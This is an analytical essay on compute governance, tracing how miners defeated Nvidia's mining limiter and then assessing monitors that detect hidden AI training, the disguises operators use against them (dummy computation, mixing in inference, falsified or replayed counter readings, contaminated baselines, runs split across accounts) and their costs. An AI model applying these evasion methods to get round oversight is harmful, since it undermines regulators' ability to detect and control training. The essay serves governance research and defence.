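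Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had digitally signed it. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and would never expire. The driver did less damage than it might have because it was for Windows, and large mining operations mostly used Linux.

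In May 2021, Nvidia began shipping revised RTX 3060s whose firmware blocked older drivers. Later that month, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. The RTX 3090 stayed unrestricted because its $1,500 price made it a poor investment for most miners.

In August, about three months after the revised limiter was introduced, the developer of a mining program called NBMiner found a way to recover up to 70% of full speed. Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* reports that this raised the RTX 3060 Ti's speed from about 30 MH/s to as much as 41, compared with about 60 before Nvidia limited it. On 7 October, another program, T-Rex, let owners mine Ethereum and a second currency at the same time.

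NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a full unlock for most of the cards on 7 May 2022. It did not publish its method. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs* suggests that NiceHash wanted to stop rival programs from copying the method, while Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumes that the company wanted to make it harder for Nvidia to develop a fix. Less than two weeks later, NiceHash recovered 90% of the mining speed of two newer cards that had a third version of the limiter.

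The RTX 3080 Ti had the limiter from its launch, and testers measured it at every stage:

| Stage | Ethereum speed, MH/s | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter working | 64 | 55% |
| Partial unlock, from August 2021 | 80 to 88 | 69% to 76% |
| Mining two currencies, from October 2021 | 34 to 35 | 30% |
| Full unlock, May 2022 | 117 | 100% |

The mining service 2Miners measured the limited and two-currency speeds and estimated the card's full speed at 116 MH/s. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Tested In Ethereum Mining* gives the lowest partial-unlock speed, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives the full-unlock speed.

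Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. A month later Nvidia removed the limiter in a driver update without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). The full unlock had been useful for only four months before Ethereum mining ended. The revised limiter had kept Ethereum mining below full speed for nearly a year, which was most of the time between the limiter's release and the end of Ethereum mining.

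It is much harder to tell whether the limiter helped gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* reports that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, months before the full unlock. Cryptocurrency prices were also falling, which would have discouraged miners even without the limiter.

### Two currencies on one card

Miners could get around the limiter by mining two currencies at once, although Ethereum mining stayed restricted. In 2Miners' test, the RTX 3080 Ti mined Ethereum at about 30% of full speed and Ravencoin at about 65%. The card was using about 95% of its capacity, but it mined less Ethereum than it would have if it mined only Ethereum with the limiter on. Liu points out in *Cryptominers Bypass Nvidia LHR Limiters By Mining Two Coins at Once* that owners could not reverse the split to give Ethereum the larger share.

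PC Gamer's *Nvidia GPU mining limiter 100% dodged by mining two cryptocurrencies at once* (2021) overstates what owners gained, because an hour spent on Ravencoin paid less than an hour on Ethereum. A miner's post in the forum thread *Trex 0.24.0 lhr dual mining unlock* makes it possible to estimate the difference. He ran an RTX 3060 Ti in both ways and priced the results on the same day. With the partial unlock, the card mined Ethereum at 42 MH/s and earned $2.60 a day, or 6.2 cents for each MH/s. The same rate gives the income at full and half speed:

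| Use of the card | Ethereum, MH/s | Ravencoin, MH/s | Income a day | Share of full income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter working | 30 | 0 | $1.86 | 50% |
| Partial unlock | 42 | 0 | $2.60 | 70% |
| Two currencies | 20 | 17 | $2.90 | 78% |
| No limiter | 60 | 0 | $3.71 | 100% |

Mixing earned about $1 a day more than the limiter would have allowed, recovering more than half of the lost income. It drew 140 watts, 20 more than the partial unlock, which adds only 4 cents a day to the electricity cost at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. But these are one person's measurements, and owners of other cards reported varied results.

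The same figures show a weakness in the limiter. Restricting one kind of work cannot push a chip's earnings below what the next best kind pays. Mining Ethereum at 20 MH/s would have earned $1.24, so Ravencoin brought in the other $1.66. Another forum member gave the card's full Ravencoin speed as 28 MH/s, which would have earned about $2.73. An owner could therefore have mined only Ravencoin, without unlocking the card, and still earned 74% of the unrestricted income.

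Nvidia had expected the alternative cryptocurrencies to be too small to matter, which was reasonable for the market as a whole. A cryptocurrency pays its miners a roughly fixed total number of coins each day, so if every owner of a limited card had started mining Ravencoin, each would have received much less.

### Mixed work on AI chips

AI chips also have other work that pays, mainly serving models to customers. Suppose a throttle let training use only part of each chip's speed and left the rest free for other work. The operator could then spread a training run over more chips and earn back part of their cost:

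cost multiple = (1 − b × r) ÷ a

Here a is the share of full speed that training gets, b is the share that the other work gets, and r is what a chip doing only the other work would earn, as a multiple of its own cost. The RTX 3080 Ti test gives shares of 0.30 for a and 0.65 for b. With those shares, the multiple is about 1.2 if serving customers covers the full cost of a chip, 2.25 if it covers half the cost, and 3.3 if there is no other income.

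The number of chips rises 3.3-fold in every case. The 10^26 FLOP run that needs 29,000 H100s for a hundred days would need about 97,000, and more networking. A developer that already serves customers on that many chips might find this fairly easy, because it would only give up some serving capacity for a few months, but a developer short of chips would find it very hard.

Mixing workloads is a weaker workaround for an AI developer than for a miner. Miners did not care which currency their income came from, and Nvidia wanted to reduce that income, so a limiter that held Ethereum mining at 30% still failed if miners made up the difference with Ravencoin. A regulator who wanted less AI training would be satisfied with training held at 30%, whatever the chips earned from other work.

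Mixing workloads also takes memory. The RTX cards had to hold separate data for each currency, and some had too little memory to do so. An AI chip would have to hold its part of the model in training along with the model it was serving, or keep swapping the two in and out of memory. A regulator could also block mixing by slowing the whole chip whenever it detected any training, although a false alarm would then slow lawful work too.

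### A harder target and a better-defended chip

Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm, but AI developers can change how they train. DeepSeek changed its number format, how it divided the model and its communication schedule for a single run. Training and serving also use much of the same arithmetic. AI training is therefore harder to detect than Ethereum mining, and an operator could make it harder still by adding dummy computation.

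Slowing the chip is easier than detecting which workloads to slow. Ma and Forzani estimate that their throttles would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), which is negligible on a large chip. For the trigger, they suggest only a classifier on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) links to a later headline claiming that the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, has limiters for both AI and mining. That headline is weak evidence that anyone has solved the detection problem.

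Nvidia also had little reason to defend its mining limiter. The company made money on every card it sold, whoever bought it, and no law required the feature. Nvidia has since opposed stronger controls, arguing in a 2025 post that hardware kill switches create single points of failure and undermine security.

A legal requirement would give chipmakers more reason to maintain a limiter, and better hardware would make it easier to repair. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, proposes a security module that stops an AI chip from working unless its firmware is up to date. That would have limited the damage from Nvidia's mistaken driver, which kept working because nothing forced owners to replace it. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate protection in 18 months to four years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further, proposing thousands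 of security blocks in each chip that separately check whether the owner has permission to use it, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating one component.

The attackers would also be different. Once one programmer had defeated Nvidia's limiter, thousands of miners could download the same program, and Nvidia learned from the publicity that the limiter had failed. A frontier developer would have to find its own method, but could keep it secret and spend far more on it. If a throttle halved the speed of the $140 million training run from the earlier example, defeating the throttle would save another $140 million. CNAS warns that existing commercial chip security is not generally designed to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

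Partial or unreliable unlocks are much less useful for AI training than for mining. Mining cards work independently, so when one slows down, its owner loses income only from that card. One forum member's RTX 3060 Ti fluctuated between 15 and 20 MH/s on each currency and still earned more than it did with a single currency. In ordinary training, one slow chip holds up the rest. If a throttle slowed each chip at random in one step out of 10,000, a run on 29,000 chips would have at least one slow chip in about 94% of its steps. Low-communication training would reduce this loss, especially in versions that let each copy of the model run at its own pace.

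## Monitors that try to recognise training, and the cost of disguising it

Unlike Nvidia's mining limiter, a throttle on AI training would have to recognise work that developers can change. It would need a workload monitor, which is hardware or software that classifies a chip's work from the chip's behaviour. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed reliable workload classification as an unanswered research question. Four studies published between June and November 2026 give more detailed answers, and all of them consider operators who try to mislead the monitor.

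### Signs of training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an operator cannot train with only the energy of inference, because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. That is true for each token, but a monitor usually doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip busy with customers' requests can also draw a lot of power. Monitors therefore depend heavily on how a chip's activity changes over time.

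During training, the chips in a large cluster draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients, in unison and in a regular cycle of about a second. Serving usually has no such rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length. On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is the optimiser's update of the parameters, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and its power briefly dips.

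Training a model and serving it also use memory differently. Training needs space for gradients and the optimiser's stored values, and usually fills it early in the run. A chip that serves a model holds the weights and the intermediate results of current conversations, which are added and cleared as conversations start and end.

Another sign is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. It is high in training and when a model reads a prompt, because the chip uses each weight on many tokens at once. It is low when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the weights again for every new token. But of the 286 kinds of non-training AI work that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100, 101 fell within training's range.

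Traffic between chips is hard to hide because copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips, and attribute this partly to traffic on the fast links between the chips. However, the counters they read do not cover those links, so their monitor can only have detected this traffic through its effects on other readings.

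### Counters on the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They read each counter once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their monitor correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs that were not used to build it. It gave a false alarm in 3.06% of the windows that contained no training.

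A false-alarm rate of 3% is high for a large data centre. With 10,000 chips serving customers, the monitor would wrongly flag about 300 at any moment. If every alarm triggered a throttle, lawful services would keep slowing down. A regulator could require stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alarm, but the monitor would then miss more training.

The researchers also spent five rounds altering training to mislead the monitor and improving the monitor in response. A version trained only on ordinary work missed some disguises completely, but once the monitor was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%. In the last round, the researchers designed disguises with full knowledge of how the monitor worked, and it detected only 43% to 87% of the training hidden by unfamiliar ones.

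Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the monitor has the advantage. That may be too optimistic, because in their study the monitor's designers received labelled examples of every disguise. A regulator would not get examples of a disguise that had succeeded. The experiments also used at most eight chips at a time, so they did not test a frontier cluster.

A more basic weakness is that an operator who owns the chips controls the software that reads the counters, and could make it report false values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will protect the readings, sign them and check that nobody has altered the monitoring program. A customer who rents chips has less opportunity to tamper, because the cloud provider controls the machine.

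### Meters outside the chip

A regulator can avoid relying on the operator's software by installing its own meter. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their monitor distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

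They then recorded 680 samples of training under four disguises. The monitor caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even without examples of the disguise in question. It caught 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An extra test for the optimiser update raised that to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of training. It learned what an H200's current looked like during the operator's declared work, then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms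 an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Kimpson used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise until the monitor misses it.

This approach depends on complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A company that launched a new service without making a new recording might have the same problem. It is more dangerous if an operator contaminates the recording with training, because the monitor can then miss hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the fault. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every contaminated recording.

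One meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter that looks for the regular cycle of training and tracks the cycle as its speed drifts. The meter needs only two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

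Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested hid much training from this meter. Its most effective form hid 73% of five-minute windows. But a real run lasts much longer, and a day of readings exposed 87% of the 200 simulated runs. Of the 26 that remained undetected, 25 would have escaped this test however long it continued.

| Monitor | What it reads | Main result | Hardest unfamiliar disguise | False alarms |
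|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip | 98.2% of windows classified correctly | 43% detected | 3.06% of windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% of samples classified correctly | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra test | Included in the 97% |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | All 188 hidden episodes detected | At least 99.9% of windows | One in 8.8 hours |
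| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a data centre, simulated | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day | 1% of windows, 0.1% of day-long runs |

The results for the data-centre meter are the least certain, because nobody has tested it at a real data centre. Some lawful work, such as answering a large batch of stored requests, may have a power cycle like that of training. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to protect the electricity grid can also hide the cycle, in which case the regulator would need to put the meter closer to the chips.

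### The price of dummy computation

Dummy computation is work that an operator runs only to change how a chip's activity looks. Suppose a training run needs F useful operations, each chip does R operations a second, and a share u of those operations is useful. The run then needs F ÷ (u × R) chip-seconds instead of F ÷ R, so

cost multiple = 1 ÷ u.

u is the useful share of the operations the chip performs, while utilisation is useful work as a share of the chip's peak speed. If half the operations are dummy work, utilisation falls from 40% to 20% and the run costs twice as much. If only a tenth are useful, it costs ten times as much.

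An operator with customers could use their requests as filler instead. The earlier formula for mixed work then gives

cost multiple = (1 − (1 − u) × r) ÷ u,

where r is the income from a chip that only serves customers, divided by the cost of that chip. Dummy work earns nothing, so r is 0 and the formula goes back to 1 ÷ u. The table applies both formulas to the 10^26 FLOP run, which takes 29,000 H100s a hundred days and costs about $140 million without filler:

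| Useful share | H100s needed | Multiple with dummy work | If serving covers half a chip's cost | If serving covers the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-quarters | 39,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Half | 58,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A quarter | 116,000 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A tenth | 290,000 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |

Income from customers pays for part of the disguise, as the second currency did for miners who ran two on one card. But the operator needs just as many chips as with dummy work, and enough customers to keep them busy. If a tenth of the chips' work is training, the operator needs 290,000 H100s and enough customers to use nine-tenths of their capacity, which only a very large provider could manage.

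Filler that does useful work, such as real inference, does not necessarily disguise training better than filler that does none. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window in which training ran beside real inference on the same chip. Rahman and Tajdari tested mixtures of training and inference in several proportions, and their monitor detected an average of 87% of these mixtures when they were new to it.

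The disguises measured so far cost about as much as the milder cases in the table. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69% and so multiplied the cost by 1.4 to 3.3. That would add $55 million to $320 million to the $140 million run. The disguise that worked best against the data-centre meter barely slowed the chips, but the model learned less from each token. In tests on a 30-million-parameter model, Kimpson and colleagues found that its two strongest forms needed 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same loss, so k, the factor for extra arithmetic, was 1.9 and 3.7. The form with the smaller penalty also hid more training, and tuning the training settings reduced its penalty from 93% to 81%. Nobody has measured the penalty on a large model.

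A frontier developer could afford these multiples, so the cost alone would probably not deter it. The risk of detection matters more, because most of these disguises still failed against a monitor prepared for deception.

Dummy work can help only against a monitor that tries to recognise training by its patterns. Under a quota of operations, it hurts the operator, because the chip counts useful and useless operations alike. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could just finish the 10^26 run within a month's quota. If half their operations were dummy work, they would use up the quota with the run half finished and have to continue the next month. Dummy work also slows the run under a speed cap, because it takes up part of the permitted speed.

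Disguising training also doesn't get around a cap on link bandwidth. The copies of the model still have to exchange the same number of bytes, and the capped link takes just as long to carry them whatever else the chips are calculating.

An operator does not need to disguise reinforcement learning rollouts, because they are inference and a monitor that labels them as inference is correct. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as the two become more alike.

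### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed examining what a chip holds in memory instead of the pattern of its activity. His system works like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses its work and saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only those weights, and stores it where the owner cannot change it.
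2. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and compare the stored hashes with the owner's records.
4. A computer that both sides trust reruns parts of the recorded training to check that they produce the recorded weights.

Adding dummy work would be a poor response to this system, because a run that takes twice the chip-time is exposed to about twice as many random snapshots.

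An operator might instead hope to escape by using more chips for less time each, so that many of them finish their share without a snapshot. Shavit's Theorem 1 proves that this cannot reduce the chance of detection. Suppose the run needs N chip-days in total and each chip works on it for t days, so the operator uses N ÷ t chips. If each chip saves an average of f snapshots a day at random times, the chance that it saves at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−ft). The chance that a chip picked at random from the owner's C chips contains evidence is therefore

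q = (N ÷ (C × t)) × (1 − e^(−ft)).

If the inspectors check s chips, their chance of finding evidence is

1 − (1 − q)^s.

Take an owner with 1,000 chips and a forbidden run of 3,000 chip-days. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspectors check 20 chips after the run:

| Chips used | Days each | Expected snapshots | Chips with at least one | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
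| 100 | 30 | 300 | 95 | 86% |
| 300 | 10 | 300 | 190 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 300 | 259 | 99.8% |

Spreading a training run over more chips doesn't change the total number of snapshots, because the total chip-time stays the same. If 100 chips hold 300 snapshots, most hold several, but an inspector needs to find only one. Spreading the same 300 snapshots over more chips therefore makes a random inspection more likely to find one. Shavit's published proof leaves a logarithm out of one derivative, but the correct derivative is also never negative, so the theorem still holds.

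Using fewer chips for longer doesn't help the operator much either. Each inspection is less likely to reach one of those chips, but more inspections take place during the run. Shavit calculates that stretching a run by up to 100 times reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

The theorem assumes that every chip in the run saves snapshots, that its owner cannot forge them, and that inspectors choose from a complete list of chips. A complete list requires the kind of register that small clusters could escape in Rahman's simulation. If several owners share a run, inspectors have to treat all their chips as one group. The theorem also assumes that splitting a run takes no extra chip-time. Splitting usually does take extra chip-time, which would give inspectors more snapshots to find.

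Exemptions are a harder problem because scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, which Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish from training. He therefore expects some chips to run without the snapshot firmware at first, and the theorem doesn't cover those chips. Better workload monitors could reduce the number of exemptions, so the two approaches could support each other.

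The number of inspections looks manageable for large runs. Shavit considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs need many more inspections. The system also needs a reliable way to detect false training records, which Shavit left as an open problem.

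### Runs split across accounts

Cloud providers already keep records that could reveal a split run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways a customer might avoid a reporting threshold. The customer could train in stages, passing a partly trained model from one account to the next, or train copies under several accounts at once and exchange updates between them. The customer could also make training look like other work.

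The researchers think providers could detect all three if five conditions hold:

- Fewer than ten providers can run frontier training.
- Providers record the hardware, running time, network traffic and energy use of each job.
- They verify their customers' identities.
- They share reports on large jobs with each other or a regulator.
- The customer wants the model within about 18 months.

The first condition makes splitting harder to hide. A customer who wants to keep every part of a 10^26 FLOP run below 10^25 needs at least 11 accounts. If there are only nine providers, at least one of them must host two or more of these accounts, and it could link them by the customer's identity. If the customer used false identities, the provider would have to notice similar jobs or traffic between the accounts.

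Seferis and Fist consider a training run effectively prevented if avoiding detection makes it take three years or more, because the state of the art will have advanced by then. This reasoning applies better to commercial developers than to governments, which may be willing to wait.

The plan in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which first proposed cloud providers as record keepers for AI regulation, relies partly on workload classification. The paper cites earlier monitors that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but warns that those results may not apply to frontier work in real data centres. The 2026 studies make this part of the plan more credible, though their largest experiments used only eight chips.

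Sharing reports between providers would not catch a developer that trains in its own data centres, because no independent provider would have records of the run. Low-communication training weakens the approach further. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that such training makes splitting more likely and large runs harder to detect.

### What the records reveal about lawful users

The nine counters used by Rahman and Tajdari contain no model weights, training data or customer text. They can still show when a company is training, for how long and on how many chips, which a competitor would like to know.

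More detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of models from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Other studies reconstructed users' text from a record of which experts a model had used. A regulator can reduce this risk by measuring less often. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their monitor was almost as accurate with one in every 256. The meter could also analyse the readings on site and send out only alarms, although inspectors might need the original readings to settle a dispute.

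Shavit's system sends inspectors hashes of a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. Detailed checks run on a computer with no outside connection and no permanent storage, so inspectors learn whether the run complied without seeing the model or its data. In return, developers have to keep extensive records and accept physical inspections.

Matching accounts across providers creates a different privacy problem. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, but each customer must have the same identifier at every provider. Whoever holds the combined records can see where each customer buys computing and how much it uses. This loss of privacy may be justified to catch large hidden runs if the records cover only the few customers with very large jobs.

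Catching runs split into small pieces requires records on many more people. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring computing use below the reporting threshold, partly to detect such splitting. Suppose 100 of 100,000 small accounts belong to secret split runs. If a monitor caught 99 of those and wrongly flagged 3% of the other accounts, about 97% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Many small customers also train models lawfully, so correctly identifying an account as training a model would not be evidence of a violation. Investigators would need to show that several accounts were working on the same model, which would require looking more closely at thousands of lawful customers.
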